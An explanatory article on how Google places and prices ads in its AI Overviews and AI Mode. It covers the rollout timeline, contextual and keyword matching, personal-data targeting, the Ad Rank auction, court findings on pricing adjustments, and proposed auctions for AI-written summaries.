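# Advertising in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

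## Google's results page, its advertising and its AI answers

Google Search is a web search engine run by Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Google (2025) reported in May 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Search is free for users and funded by advertisers, who for most of its history bought places around a list of links to other websites. Since 2024, Google has also sold places around and inside answers written by its own AI, first in AI Overviews and then in AI Mode, a conversational feature.

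### The results page and payment per click

Google's results page mixes paid and unpaid material. Organic results are links or product listings that nobody paid Google to show. Sponsored placements are positions that advertisers pay for, and Google labels them "Sponsored". Many are text ads, which resemble an ordinary link with a headline and a line or two of description. Others are Shopping ads, which show a product with its picture, price and seller. Not every search brings up ads. Someone who types "running shoes" will probably see several, while someone who asks for the capital of Peru will probably see none, because few companies have anything to sell in response. Google describes this difference in terms of commercial intent, which is its estimate that a searcher may want to buy something, now or as a next step.

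Advertisers on the results page normally pay only when somebody clicks their ad, at a price set by auction. Google's income from these ads therefore depends on the number of paid clicks and the average price of a click. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), which cites Alphabet's quarterly filing, paid clicks rose 8 percent and the cost per click rose 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Together, these increases imply about 12 percent more revenue from clicks. Under this arrangement, Google earns nothing from an ad that a searcher reads but doesn't click, so it matters a good deal whether people still click on anything after reading an AI answer.

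### What AI Overviews and AI Mode are

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary with source links that appears on the ordinary results page for some searches, alongside the organic results and ads. Google shows it automatically, without the searcher asking for it. *About ads and AI Overviews*, Google's help page for advertisers, says that overviews generally appear for "no one right answer" queries, such as complex questions or ones where it helps to draw on several web pages. *AI features and your website*, its guide for website owners, adds that overviews appear only when Google's systems determine that they add something to classic search, and that often they do not appear.

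AI Mode replaces the results page with a written answer that includes links. It is a separate tab inside Google Search, next to "All" and "Images", according to *Google AI Mode ads*, by Adthena, a company that monitors search advertising. Users ask a question by text, voice or image and can then follow up with more. Google has said that AI Mode questions are nearly three times as long as traditional searches.

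AI Overviews and AI Mode assemble their answers in broadly the same way. Google's software looks up information to supplement what a language model learned in training. It may run several related searches across subtopics at the same time and combine the results, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". For one question from Google's own publicity, how to build a website for a small business with limited resources, the searches might cover website builders with free plans, the price of a domain name and the pages a small firm's site needs. For AI Mode, the material includes live web pages, the Knowledge Graph (Google's database of facts about the world) and the Shopping Graph (its database of billions of products), as Google told the trade site Search Engine Roundtable in *Google AI Mode Now In 180 Countries & Gains Agentic Features* (2025). Gemini, Google's family of AI models, turns this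 material into a single written response. Meanwhile, the software finds further web pages that support the text, and Google displays links to them.

The only technical requirements for a page to appear as one of these links are that Google has indexed it and may show a snippet (a short extract) of it in ordinary results. Google says the method produces a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search, but gives site owners no figures. AI Overviews and AI Mode may run on different models and techniques, so the same question can get different answers and links in each. Google also warns users that the responses may include mistakes. All of this comes from Google, which does not explain how the software chooses its sub-searches or the pages it relies on.

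Google made AI Overviews a default part of Search in the US in May 2024. That October, it extended them to more than 100 countries and expected them to reach over a billion people a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Overviews In Search To Over 100 Countries*. Google later reported more than 2 billion monthly users, in over 200 countries and territories and 40 languages.

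AI Mode started in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment in the US. It began rolling out to the general US public in mid-June, followed by India and the UK, according to Search Engine Land's *Google releases AI Mode in the UK*. By late August it was available in 180 countries, still only in English. A later expansion added more than 35 languages and over 40 countries and territories, many of them European, as two Google managers, Adams and Sinclair, wrote in *AI Mode has landed*. In August 2026 Adthena cited a Google figure of around 1 billion monthly users.

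Google supplied all these user numbers, and the two products' totals are not really comparable. Overviews appear on the results page without the user asking for them, so their total presumably includes people who scrolled past, whereas most users of AI Mode have at some point chosen to open it. This distinction may not last, as Google's chief executive described people adopting "one seamless search experience" across the two when he spoke to investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

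### Where the ads can appear

Ads can appear above, below or inside an AI Overview. Existing text, Shopping, local and app ads are eligible to appear above or below it in all of the 200 or more markets that have AI Overviews, and Google fills those positions through its existing auction.

An ad inside an overview appears in a separate section labeled "Sponsored." Search Engine Land wrote that the ad in the one picture Google provided at the launch looked like a typical Shopping ad placed directly below the generated text. In Google's example, a searcher asks how to get a grass stain out of jeans. The overview suggests household remedies and commercial stain removers, then shows Shopping ads for stain removers, so the searcher doesn't have to search again for the product.

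Google restricts ads inside an AI Overview much more tightly. According to its help page in July 2026, only text and Shopping ads could appear there, and only in English in twelve countries. Google also kept ads out of overviews on subjects it classes as sensitive, including adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics. Advertisers in those fields can still appear above or below the overview, as the trade site PPC Land points out. In June 2025, Google's liaison to advertisers, Ginny Marvin, told a marketer that a single ad could not appear inside an overview and above or below it at the same time, Search Engine Land reported.

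AI Mode has no list of results for ads to appear above. When Google announced its first test of ads there, it said they might appear below the answer or be integrated into it. Someone who asked how to build a small-business website would get a step-by-step guide, possibly with an ad for a website builder. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes a shopper who wants a phone with a good camera and long battery life and may see sponsored product listings alongside the AI-generated recommendations.

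Multiturn ads, the newest position, appear in answers to follow-up questions. In another of Sood's examples, someone asks AI Mode about laptops and then asks it to show only models under $1,000. The second answer can now include ads too.

### How the rollout went

Google opened these places in stages:

- May 2024: Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the US. Ads already appeared above and below them, and the head of Google's advertising business, Srinivasan (2024), in *Ads creativity and performance at scale with Google AI*, announced a coming test of ads inside them.
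- 3 October 2024: The first ads inside AI Overviews went live for mobile users in the US. Google made the announcement in *New ways for marketers to reach customers with AI Overviews and Lens*, and Fortune (2024) reported the start of a wide rollout the same day.
- 21 May 2025: Google extended the ads inside AI Overviews to desktop computers in the US and said that it was starting to test ads in AI Mode.
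- 19 December 2025: Ads inside AI Overviews reached eleven more countries: Australia, Canada, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore.
- January to May 2026: Google brought in new formats, starting with a January pilot of special offers to shoppers in AI Mode. In May it announced several more in which Gemini writes part of the ad, as the company set out in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026).
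- 28 October 2026: Ads in AI Mode expanded from the US to ten more countries, the same list as in December 2025 but without Indonesia. Google launched multiturn ads in the US at the same time, as Search Engine Roundtable reported.

Most dates in this list are announcement dates, and outsiders often saw little for months afterwards. In May 2025, seven months after the mobile launch, *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) still called ads inside AI Overviews "super rare", although one search specialist, Brodie Clark, had just found some on desktop. According to PPC Land, Adthena's monitoring first detected them on 24 November 2025, with 13 instances in 25,000 results pages, or about 0.05 percent. This suggests that Google used the format sparingly at the time, but the rate can't be applied to Google Search as a whole because nothing indicates that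 the 25,000 pages were a random sample of searches.

Ads in AI Mode followed a similar course. Google spoke of starting its test in May 2025, but Engadget's *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries* dates the testing to November. One of the first ads that outsiders noticed there appeared in a local search for heating and air-conditioning repair. The analyst Greg Sterling posted it online, and Search Engine Roundtable reported it in *Google Ads In AI Mode Results In The Wild*. Google did not always announce changes. Advertisers learned of the December 2025 expansion from an edit to the help page, according to PPC Land. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* reports that Google rewrote that page again on the day of the October 2026 expansion, to cover AI Mode as well as AI Overviews, and linked to it in the announcement without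 mentioning what had changed.

Shashi Thakur, a Google vice-president responsible for search ads, said the company also planned to bring ads in AI Mode to Brazil, Mexico and the UK in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame in *Em disputa com ChatGPT, Google abre nova frente de publicidade* (2026). On 10 November, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) still listed all three launches as upcoming. None seems to have happened by early December, but the only evidence is the lack of any report of a launch, and this evidence is weaker for Mexico than for the other two. AI Mode still has no ads in the European Union, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad in *إعلانات جوجل تقتحم محادثات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

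### Whose interests meet on the page

Four groups have a stake in how this works. Searchers want an answer they can rely on, and some also want to buy something. Advertisers want to reach those buyers at a cost per click that leaves a profit. Publishers, which here means anyone who runs a website, supply the pages that Google's software uses to assemble its answers, and many depend on visits from Google. Srinivasan wrote in 2024 that the company would stay focused on sending them valuable traffic. Google wants people to keep searching and advertisers to keep paying. Fortune reported in 2024 that some Google investors worried generative AI would hurt the company's search business, by far its most lucrative. A company can belong to more than one group. An online shop is an advertiser when it pays for a product listing and a publisher when its page appears among the organic results.

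## How an ad is matched to a question and its AI answer

Advertisers run ordinary campaigns and cannot book a place inside an AI answer. For each search, Google's software decides whether any of their ads suits the question and, in some positions, the answer as well. Google has published the conditions an ad must meet, but not how its software assesses them or how closely an ad must match.

### From the question to the candidate ads

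An ad can appear inside an AI Overview only if Google's systems decide to show an overview for the search. Otherwise, ads appear around the organic results as before. If an overview does appear, the software looks for commercial intent. Google says it can detect this intent from the question and the text of the overview together, so a question that names no product and has no commercial wording can still attract ads because of what the AI wrote in reply. For AI Mode, Google requires that a "search or conversation has commercial relevance", according to wording Search Engine Roundtable reported in October 2026.

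The software then draws candidates from existing campaigns. A campaign is a set of ads with a budget and rules for which searches can trigger them. Ads above or below an overview can come from Search, Shopping, Performance Max and App campaigns, but ads inside it can come only from the first three. Advertisers don't set up anything special for positions inside the overview, and they can't opt out of those positions alone.

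A candidate ad must also be relevant to the question to appear above or below the overview, and Google judges this with the same signals it uses on any other results page. An ad inside the overview must also suit the overview's content and win an auction in which price is a factor. Google tells advertisers only that it "uses existing signals and systems" to choose between the three positions.

Many questions do not trigger an ad. PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* cites two outside estimates of how often ads appear in AI Mode. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, found ads on nearly 30 percent of "ad-eligible" queries in August 2026, while Adthena put the frequency in the US at 5.8 percent. The firms have not reconciled their methods, but Similarweb left out queries it considered ineligible, which would raise its share, so the two figures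 may conflict less than they seem to.

### The green pool

In Google's own example, somebody searches for "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", which doesn't mention a product. The AI Overview suggests testing the water and cleaning the pool by removing debris or by vacuuming, which takes equipment. Google infers from the question and the suggestion together that there could be commercial intent, and searches its text and Shopping ads for "pool vacuum cleaners". One of those ads can then appear inside the overview.

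This is contextual matching, and the answer links the question to the ad. If the overview had recommended only a dose of chlorine, an ad for chlorine would presumably have fit the content, but an ad for a vacuum would not have.

If the same person instead types "pool vacuum cleaners", an ad for pool vacuums matches the words of the search, whatever the AI writes. This direct query matching works much as it did before Google had AI answers. Google's help page used to require an ad inside the overview to suit the overview's content as well. Google rewrote the page in October 2026 and now compares direct matching to standard search results, and it is unclear whether the requirement still applies. It probably makes little difference, since an answer to "pool vacuum cleaners" is unlikely to be about anything else.

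The green-pool question can also bring up ads above or below the overview if an advertiser's settings match it in the ordinary way. Google notes that advertisers are less likely to target the complex questions that produce overviews, so few will have planned for this one. Contextual matching is commercially useful because it lets a seller of pool vacuums reach people whose searches the seller would never have thought to list.

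### Which campaigns and keywords qualify

In a Search campaign, advertisers list keywords, which are words or phrases that describe the searches they want their ads to match. Each keyword has a match setting. Exact match covers searches with the same meaning as the keyword, phrase match covers searches that include that meaning, and broad match also covers related searches. AI Max is an optional addition to a Search campaign. It gives exact and phrase keywords the reach of broad match, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max, AI Search Eligibility*, and adds "keywordless" matching, in which Google's software finds suitable searches without a keyword. Shopping campaigns have no keyword list, so the software uses the product descriptions, prices and other data that retailers upload. Performance Max leaves most of the targeting to the software.

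Search Engine Journal set out the rules as they have stood since 28 October 2026. For ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, they amount to this:

| Campaign type or match setting | Direct query matching | Contextual matching |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match keyword | Yes | No |
| Phrase match keyword | Yes | No |
| Broad match keyword | Yes | Yes |
| AI Max for Search | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping campaign | Yes | Yes |
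| Performance Max campaign | Yes | Yes |

So a shop with "pool vacuum cleaners" as an exact match keyword can now show an ad in the AI answer to that search, but it also needs one of the looser options to show an ad in the answer about the green pool.

The two "Yes" entries for exact and phrase match are new. In May 2025 Google said that exact match keywords could trigger ads in AI Overviews, but by December it had reversed this, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Exact Match Can Not Show Ads In AI Overviews* (2025) reported. Karooya, a search-advertising site, quoted Ginny Marvin's explanation that the ads were not meant to match the query exactly but to serve "a deeper intent behind it".

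That argument is weaker when someone searches for a product by name, because then the query and the intent are nearly the same. In early September 2026 Anthony Higman, who runs an advertising agency, noticed that ordinary Search campaigns with strict match settings were producing ads in AI Mode. Marvin called it "a small experiment", limited to searches with "explicit and direct user intent". PPC Land reported that Higman thought Google had in effect already changed the rules. On 28 October Google published a revised help page that changed them for both AI Mode and AI Overviews, but some advertisers missed it. On 3 December one of them posted that ads from his Search campaigns were appearing in AI Overviews, and Google confirmed to Search Engine Roundtable that the change was live.

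Google has not defined "direct commercial intent" beyond its example of the pool vacuums. A search such as "best vacuum for a green pool" seems to fall between its two cases, because it names a product but also describes a problem and asks for advice. An advertiser who uses only exact match can't tell in advance how Google will classify such a search.

Exact match is also looser than its name suggests. In November 2025, advertisers documented a keyword built around "hypoallergenic" that triggered ads on thirteen searches that didn't contain the word. Mike Ryan of the advertising firm Smarter Ecommerce later analysed 383 million ad impressions from online retailers' Search campaigns in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By July 2026, only about 71 percent of the impressions that Google credited to exact match keywords were actually exact matches, down from nearly all of them in the first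 half of 2025, according to PPC Land. Ryan's figures cover Search campaigns in general, not AI answers specifically, but they make it doubtful that the October rule will limit exact match advertisers to the searches they listed.

An advertiser often has several keywords that could match the same search. Google prefers one identical to the search. If there is none, it picks the keyword with the highest Ad Rank, the score that also decides the auction. Hardly any advertisers will have a keyword identical to a long conversational question, so Ad Rank presumably decides most of these cases in AI Mode.

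### Subjects that Google excludes

Some questions cannot trigger an ad in an AI Overview, no matter how relevant the ad is. Google added its list of sensitive subjects, which includes finance, healthcare and politics, to its help page in December 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries* (2025) took this to mean that the subject of the search determines whether ads can appear. Someone who asks how to lower their blood pressure may therefore get an overview without ads.

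The list is open-ended, finishing with "and more", and Google doesn't say where each subject begins. For example, a question about which running shoes suit bad knees is about both shopping and health. Google wrote the list when the help page covered only AI Overviews. In their reports on the October rewrite, neither Search Engine Roundtable nor Search Engine Journal mentioned a change to the list or said whether it extends to AI Mode.

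### What follow-up questions add

A conversation gives Google more information than a single search because later questions often reveal what a person wants. Since the launch of multiturn ads, Google can respond to those later questions. Dan Taylor, a vice-president in Google's advertising business, has said that ads shown too early in an AI Mode conversation feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem", according to PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode doubling down on conversational commerce*.

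Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable tested this on 6 November 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the conversation in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*. Schwartz first asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode recommended five models, including Apple's iPhone Duo and the Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8, and asked whether he currently used an iPhone or an Android phone. Four sponsored products followed. Three were versions of Samsung's Fold 8, and the fourth was a different Motorola phone from the one the answer had recommended.

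Schwartz then wrote that he loved iPhones and asked whether "the duo" needed a case. AI Mode called a case "highly recommended" and named several makers. Four more sponsored products appeared below the answer. The first was a $45.99 leather-style case for the iPhone Duo from Vyrloom, a company AI Mode had not named. More ads appeared after his third and fourth follow-ups.

The ads changed with the conversation, from phones to a case for a specific phone. It is harder to tell how much the earlier exchange contributed. "The duo" is unclear without it, but the second question also contained the word "iphones" and the second answer gave the product's full name, so Google could have matched the case using only that question and answer. Schwartz was not signed in to a Google account, so his emails and photos probably did not affect the ads. This was also a single conversation, and it was very commercial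 from the start.

Some people ask follow-up questions because they have become curious about something new, and others because an answer missed the point. If Google's software mistakes a correction for growing interest, it may keep advertising products the person has just tried to steer away from. Shivani Mohan, who heads data science for Google Search, said on a company podcast in October 2026 that follow-ups are growing because of new curiosity, not bad answers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel*. Mohan's team counts it against Search when users have to add words to make themselves understood. She gave no figures for how often that happens in AI Mode.

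### Personal data and the choice of ads

Two people who ask AI Mode the same question may see different ads. In March 2026 Google said ads there are relevant to the user's query, "the context of the response" and the user's interests. Under its privacy policy, Google may base ads on a person's interests and activity across its services, depending on their settings. The Indian Express article *Google’s AI personalisation could mean more targeted ads based on user data* quotes the policy's example of someone who searches for mountain bikes and later sees ads for sports equipment on YouTube.

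Google can draw on more intimate data if a user turns on Personal Intelligence, which connects Gmail, Google Photos and other Google apps to AI Mode to personalize its answers. For example, Google says that AI Mode might use past purchases recorded in Gmail or data from the user's photo library to suggest clothes for an upcoming trip.

At first, Google did not show ads to people who used Personal Intelligence. It said in March that this was not changing "right now", but that it expected to introduce ads. It began testing them in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google's privacy policy had ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos, but on 16 October the company added an exception for users who choose to share that content with another Google service that supports such ads. The same day,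 it added a note to its blog about the data used to personalise answers, saying "that same subset of data can also be used to show ads", as quoted in the German article *Googles Datenschutzerklärung und Werbung*.

Google says the ads are not based "directly" on a user's inbox or photo library. However, its software works from summaries, excerpts and inferences, which it may also use to choose ads. In an earlier explanation of how it trains its AI on connected data, Google acknowledged that when an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". If summaries for advertising work the same way, the software could sometimes choose an ad based on a complete email.

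Advertisers get no access to the connected apps, or to identifying details such as a user's name or email address, according to NDTV's *Google Might Use Your Gmail And Photos Data For Targeted Ads*. Google also says that it does not personalise ads using what it knows about sensitive categories such as a person's race, religion, sexual orientation or health. The ban on healthcare ads inside AI Overviews is a separate rule, based on the question the person asked.

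Users can disconnect the apps in their account settings. On a separate page, My Ad Center, they can also choose which data Google may use for ads, but the policy doesn't make clear whether those choices cover Gmail, Drive and Photos. Personal Intelligence is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, according to ETV Bharat's *How To Turn Off Personalised AI* (2026). AI Mode does show ads in Nigeria, so Google must choose them there without data from connected apps.

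Google has not said how much weight it gives any of this relative to the question and the answer. No one outside the company has published a comparison of the ads shown for the same questions with the apps connected and disconnected.

### Where matching can go wrong

Contextual matching depends on the answer being right, but Google's published conditions for ads don't include checking the answer. An ad must be relevant to what the overview contains, even if that is bad advice. In the green pool example, the likely cause is algae, which pool owners normally kill with chlorine before vacuuming up the debris and dead algae. An overview that left out the chlorine would still match a vacuum ad, and the searcher could spend several hundred dollars and have a green pool again within days. The ad might also make the advice more convincing, because a product sold for the purpose seems to confirm it.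 It is unknown how often ads accompany wrong answers, because Google has released no figures and none of the outside monitoring described so far covered accuracy.

Even a correct answer can raise a need that the searcher never expressed. Google's software treats the AI's suggestion to vacuum the pool as a sign of what the searcher may want to buy, whereas an ordinary search ad relies on evidence of intent from the searcher. The person with the green pool might already own a vacuum, or might rent the house and want to know what to tell the landlord. Google regards the ad as a useful next step, and sometimes it will be, since many people who ask how to clean a pool end up buying something for it. Google says its internal data from 2024 show that people find ads in AI Overviews helpful, but it gives no numbers.

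Personal data can also cause errors. When Google introduced Personal Intelligence, it acknowledged that the feature may connect unrelated topics, Search Engine Journal reported. For instance, someone who bought a pram as a present might get answers suited to a new parent, and now perhaps ads as well. Google's remedy is for users to correct AI Mode in a follow-up question, but they have to notice the error first. That is harder with an ad than with a sentence about a baby, because the ad could have appeared for many reasons.

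Advertisers can't easily catch these errors either. They have traditionally checked their matches in a report that lists the searches behind their ads. Since May 2026, the entries for AI Overviews and AI Mode may show Google's interpretation of what someone meant instead of the words they typed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads*. For example, if someone asks why their pool water is green, a company that sells pool vacuums might see only "pool vacuum cleaners" in its report.

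## How the ad auction ranks and prices places

When several ads suit a question and its AI answer, an auction decides which ads appear, in what order, and what a click on each costs. Google uses its existing search auction for ads around AI Overviews, and it has published no separate pricing rule for ads inside them or in AI Mode.

### The textbook auction

In a search auction, an advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click. The textbook auction multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted click rate, which is the share of people expected to click on it, and gives the best place to the ad with the highest score. Ranking by bid alone could give that place to an ad that nobody clicks, which would earn Google nothing. For each click, the winner pays the least that would have kept its rank, which is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted click rate. Economists call this a generalised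 second-price auction.

In a simplified example, two advertisers compete for one place. A bids $4 and has a click rate of 5 percent, so its score is 0.20. B bids $3 but has a click rate of 8 percent, so it scores 0.24 and wins. B pays A's score divided by B's click rate, which is 0.20 / 0.08 = $2.50 a click.

If A's ad fits an AI answer so well that its click rate there is 10 percent, A's score rises to 0.40 and A wins, paying 0.24 / 0.10 = $2.40 per click. That is ten cents less than B paid, but Google earns an average of 24 cents each time it shows A's ad, up from 20 cents (8 percent of $2.50) for B's.

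The rule makes bidding simple when there is only one place. If a click is worth $4 to A, A can safely bid $4, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. A bid of $3 would still have won the second auction at the same price, $2.40, but would have increased the risk of losing to a stronger rival.

### How Ad Rank differs

Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors in the score Google actually uses: the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search, and the expected effect of the ad's format and extras, such as a phone number. Context includes the searcher's location and device, the time, and the other ads and results on the page. Google doesn't say whether the text of an AI answer only determines which ads are eligible or also affects their predicted click rates, as in the example above.

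Google does not publish the formula for Ad Rank. In slides from its monopoly trial against Google, the US Justice Department (2023) complained that advertisers never learn the Ad Rank of their own ads. Google tells them only whether each component of quality is below average, average or above average.

Google runs a different auction for each ad location on the page. In each one it calculates Ad Rank first to decide which ads are eligible and again to put them in order. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* illustrates the effect on prices with five advertisers, a minimum Ad Rank of 40 above the results and a minimum of 8 below them:

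| Ad Rank | Place | What the advertiser must beat |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | First above the results | The rival with 50 |
| 50 | Second above the results | Google's minimum of 40 |
| 30 | First below the results | The rival with 10 |
| 10 | Second below the results | Google's minimum of 8 |
| 5 | None | – |

Google's minimums set two of the four prices here. They also left two of the four places above the results empty, because only two ads qualified.

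According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the minimums change from one auction to the next with the subject of the search and the user's location and device. They are also higher for low-quality ads and for places near the top of the page. An ad with no eligible rival pays a reserve price, which comes from the threshold and can be "relatively expensive". If the AI answer in the earlier example had a minimum score of 0.30, B would drop out and A, with no competitor left, would pay $3.00 a click instead of $2.40. Google counts ads inside overviews as "Top Ads" in its reports, but has not said what minimums it applies to them.

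### The court's findings on price adjustments

Google can also raise prices by changing the auction. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and found that it had repeatedly raised text ad prices this way. The adjustments, which Google called "pricing knobs", raised prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency*, which draws on Mehta's later opinion on remedies. Google's surveys showed that advertisers noticed the higher costs but did not realise Google was causing them.

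The 2024 opinion covers three of these knobs: format pricing, squashing and a randomised form of the auction. Their effects are easiest to see in the auction that B won at $2.50 a click.

Google's format pricing included a 2017 project called Momiji. According to Search Engine Land's summary of the Justice Department's account, Google inflated the runner-up's bid, so the winner paid about 15 percent more. If Google raised runner-up A's score by 15 percent, from 0.20 to 0.23, B would still win but would pay about $2.88.

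Squashing boosts ads whose predicted click rate is well below the best one. If Google treated A's 5 percent as 5.5 percent, A would score 0.22 and B would pay $2.75. A larger boost could give A the place, although fewer people would click on its ad than on B's. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* quotes a phrase that fits this outcome: "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue".

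In the randomised auction, Google sometimes swaps the top two ads when their scores are close. B could then lose the place despite scoring higher than A, so it would have a reason to bid more to widen the gap.

Search Engine Land reported Google's reply that "advertisers never pay more than their maximum bid". The prices above are consistent with this, since none exceeds B's $3 bid. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that Google can raise the price toward that maximum even when what competitors offer hasn't changed.

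### Whether it is still a second-price auction

Some advertisers say that Google has abandoned the second-price principle. Apart from the court's findings, the best public evidence for this is on Google's help pages. *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* begins with the second-price rule, that an advertiser pays only what it needs to clear the thresholds and beat the competitor immediately below. But it later says that an advertiser with a large lead may pay more "for the benefit of the increased certainty of winning", and that competitors further down the ranking also affect the price. When two ads have similar Ad Ranks, each has "a similar opportunity" to win, which resembles the randomised auction the court described.

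The price still depends on competition, and no public evidence shows that Google routinely charges winners their full bid. But the textbook rule that a winner pays only the minimum needed to keep its place doesn't fully describe Google's current auction.

Advertisers are unlikely to learn from their own accounts whether rivals' scores really set their prices. The economist Gans (2026) explains why in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 in an auction it believes to be second-price, and $6 would have been enough to win. If the seller charges $10, the advertiser can't rule out that a rival also bid $10. When reports show only how often the advertiser wins and what it pays on average, it can't distinguish the two cases with any fixed bid. A report that flagged every charge equal to the bid would quickly expose a seller that was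 overcharging in this way. Gans studied the US Federal Trade Commission's August 2026 allegations against Amazon, so the paper is not evidence that Google does this. But Google's advertisers have a similar problem, because they can't see their rivals' scores.

Another complaint concerns automated bidding. Many advertisers let Google's software bid for them and give it a target, such as an average cost of $10 per sale. Since 17 August 2026, the software has steered campaigns limited by their budgets more consistently toward their targets, even if they were doing better than the target. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 target that has been getting sales for $5 will move toward $10. If its average cost reached $10, a budget of $1,000 would buy 100 sales instead of 200.

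The change doesn't help campaigns that are missing their targets. Google's Ginny Marvin confirmed in a podcast interview that it would do nothing for a campaign with a $100 target that was paying $125, according to *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026). Daniel Toledo, who runs performance marketing at the gambling group evoke, commented that "budget is the new quality score", but neither he nor anyone else in that discussion posted data.

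Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says the change is "specifically a bidding change" and that the auction will work as before. Google also says results will be more predictable when advertisers adjust their budgets. The answer about the auction is reasonable, since an advertiser can pay more under the same pricing rule if its software bids more. But the change makes Google's promise never to charge more than an advertiser's maximum bid less useful. Advertisers that use automated bidding no longer choose the maximum for each click, and Google's pricing page excludes automated bidding from the promise.

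Some advertisers are seeking damages over Google's search and advertising technology businesses. Their contracts require arbitration, so they are bringing their claims together in a mass arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Faces Mass Arbitration as Advertisers Seek Billions* (2026). An economist hired by their lawyers estimated the potential claims at $218 billion or more, including display ads as well as search. Google says it has "strong arguments" against the claims, according to Slashdot's *Google Faces Mass Arbitration By Advertisers Seeking Billions*.

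### When an answer has fewer places

A results page can have ads at the top and the bottom, whereas an AI answer may have room for only a few. Losing the lower places changes how much advertisers are willing to bid, but it doesn't directly change the price of the top place. In Google's example, the advertiser with an Ad Rank of 80 has to beat the one with 50 whether or not there is a second place.

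Suppose a click is worth $5 to an advertiser, C, whose two rivals bid $4 and $1, and all three ads are of equal quality. The top place brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80. C could win the top place at $4 a click and make $100, or take second place at $1 a click and make $320. It therefore bids less than $4, perhaps $3, and the rival in the top place pays $3 a click. If the second place disappears, C gets nothing unless it wins the top place. It then bids its full $5 and wins, paying $4 a click.

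Relevance requirements, by contrast, tend to lower the price, because every matching condition that an ad must meet removes potential rivals. If only one ad is left, its advertiser pays the reserve price, which is the minimum Google sets. An AI answer could therefore be expensive or fairly cheap to advertise in, depending on how many ads qualify and how high the reserve price is.

AdExchanger's *Why Platforms Are Cutting Out Clipping; The Scourge Of Search Ad ‘Maxxing’* reports that Adthena counted 35 percent more participants in search auctions over the year to May 2026 and attributed most of the increase to AI Max. One agency, Collective Measures, reported that clicks had become 10 to 25 percent more expensive. Another, Mediaplus, said in Digiday's *‘CPC pain is real’* that its clients were paying 10 to 15 percent more on average. These increases apply to particular agencies' clients and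 are well above the 4 percent rise in cost per click that Alphabet reported for the third quarter of 2026. None of the figures separates ads in AI answers from other search ads.

### Auctions designed for AI-written text

Google researchers have proposed auctions in which advertisers compete for a share of an AI-written text or for influence over a conversation. There is no public evidence that Google has deployed either design in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

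Dubey, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Auctions with LLM Summaries*, consider a paragraph that a language model writes about several advertised products, perhaps comparing their features and prices. An auction normally sells something defined in advance, such as the top place on the page, but here the model hasn't yet written the text. They therefore have the auction sell "prominence". It uses the bids and predicted click rates to give each ad a share of the summary, and the language model then writes a text that follows those shares. In the version they tested, prominence determines how many words each ad gets, so an ad with a share of 0.6 would get about 60 words in a 100-word summary.

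Three conditions make it worthwhile for advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them. A higher bid must never reduce an ad's prominence, more prominence must bring more attention from readers, and the click predictions must be right on average. An advertiser pays for each increase in prominence at the lowest bid that would have earned it. Suppose a bid of $1 gets an ad 30 words and a 2 percent click rate, while a bid of $3 gets it 60 words and a 5 percent click rate. An advertiser that bids $4 pays $1 a click for the first 2 percentage points and $3 a click for the other 3. That comes to 11 cents each time the summary appears, or $2.20 a click.

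Dubey and colleagues found that this auction could produce more value than one with fixed positions or fixed lengths. They tested it on synthetic queries and ads, though, so it is unclear whether real readers would divide their attention according to the number of words. Their model's summary also consists entirely of ads, unlike Google's overviews.

In a later design, the auction chooses a follow-up for the platform to suggest to the user before it shows one ad. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about running shoes without saying what kind. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and another sells road shoes for beginners. The platform could suggest "I am looking for trail running shoes", which the user is equally likely to click or not. The ad place is worth $30 to the trail seller if the user clicks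 and $18 to the road seller if not, and in each case it is worth nothing to the other seller. Its average value is therefore $24. A narrower suggestion, "I am an experienced trail runner", produces an average of only $20.25, so the auction chooses the broader one.

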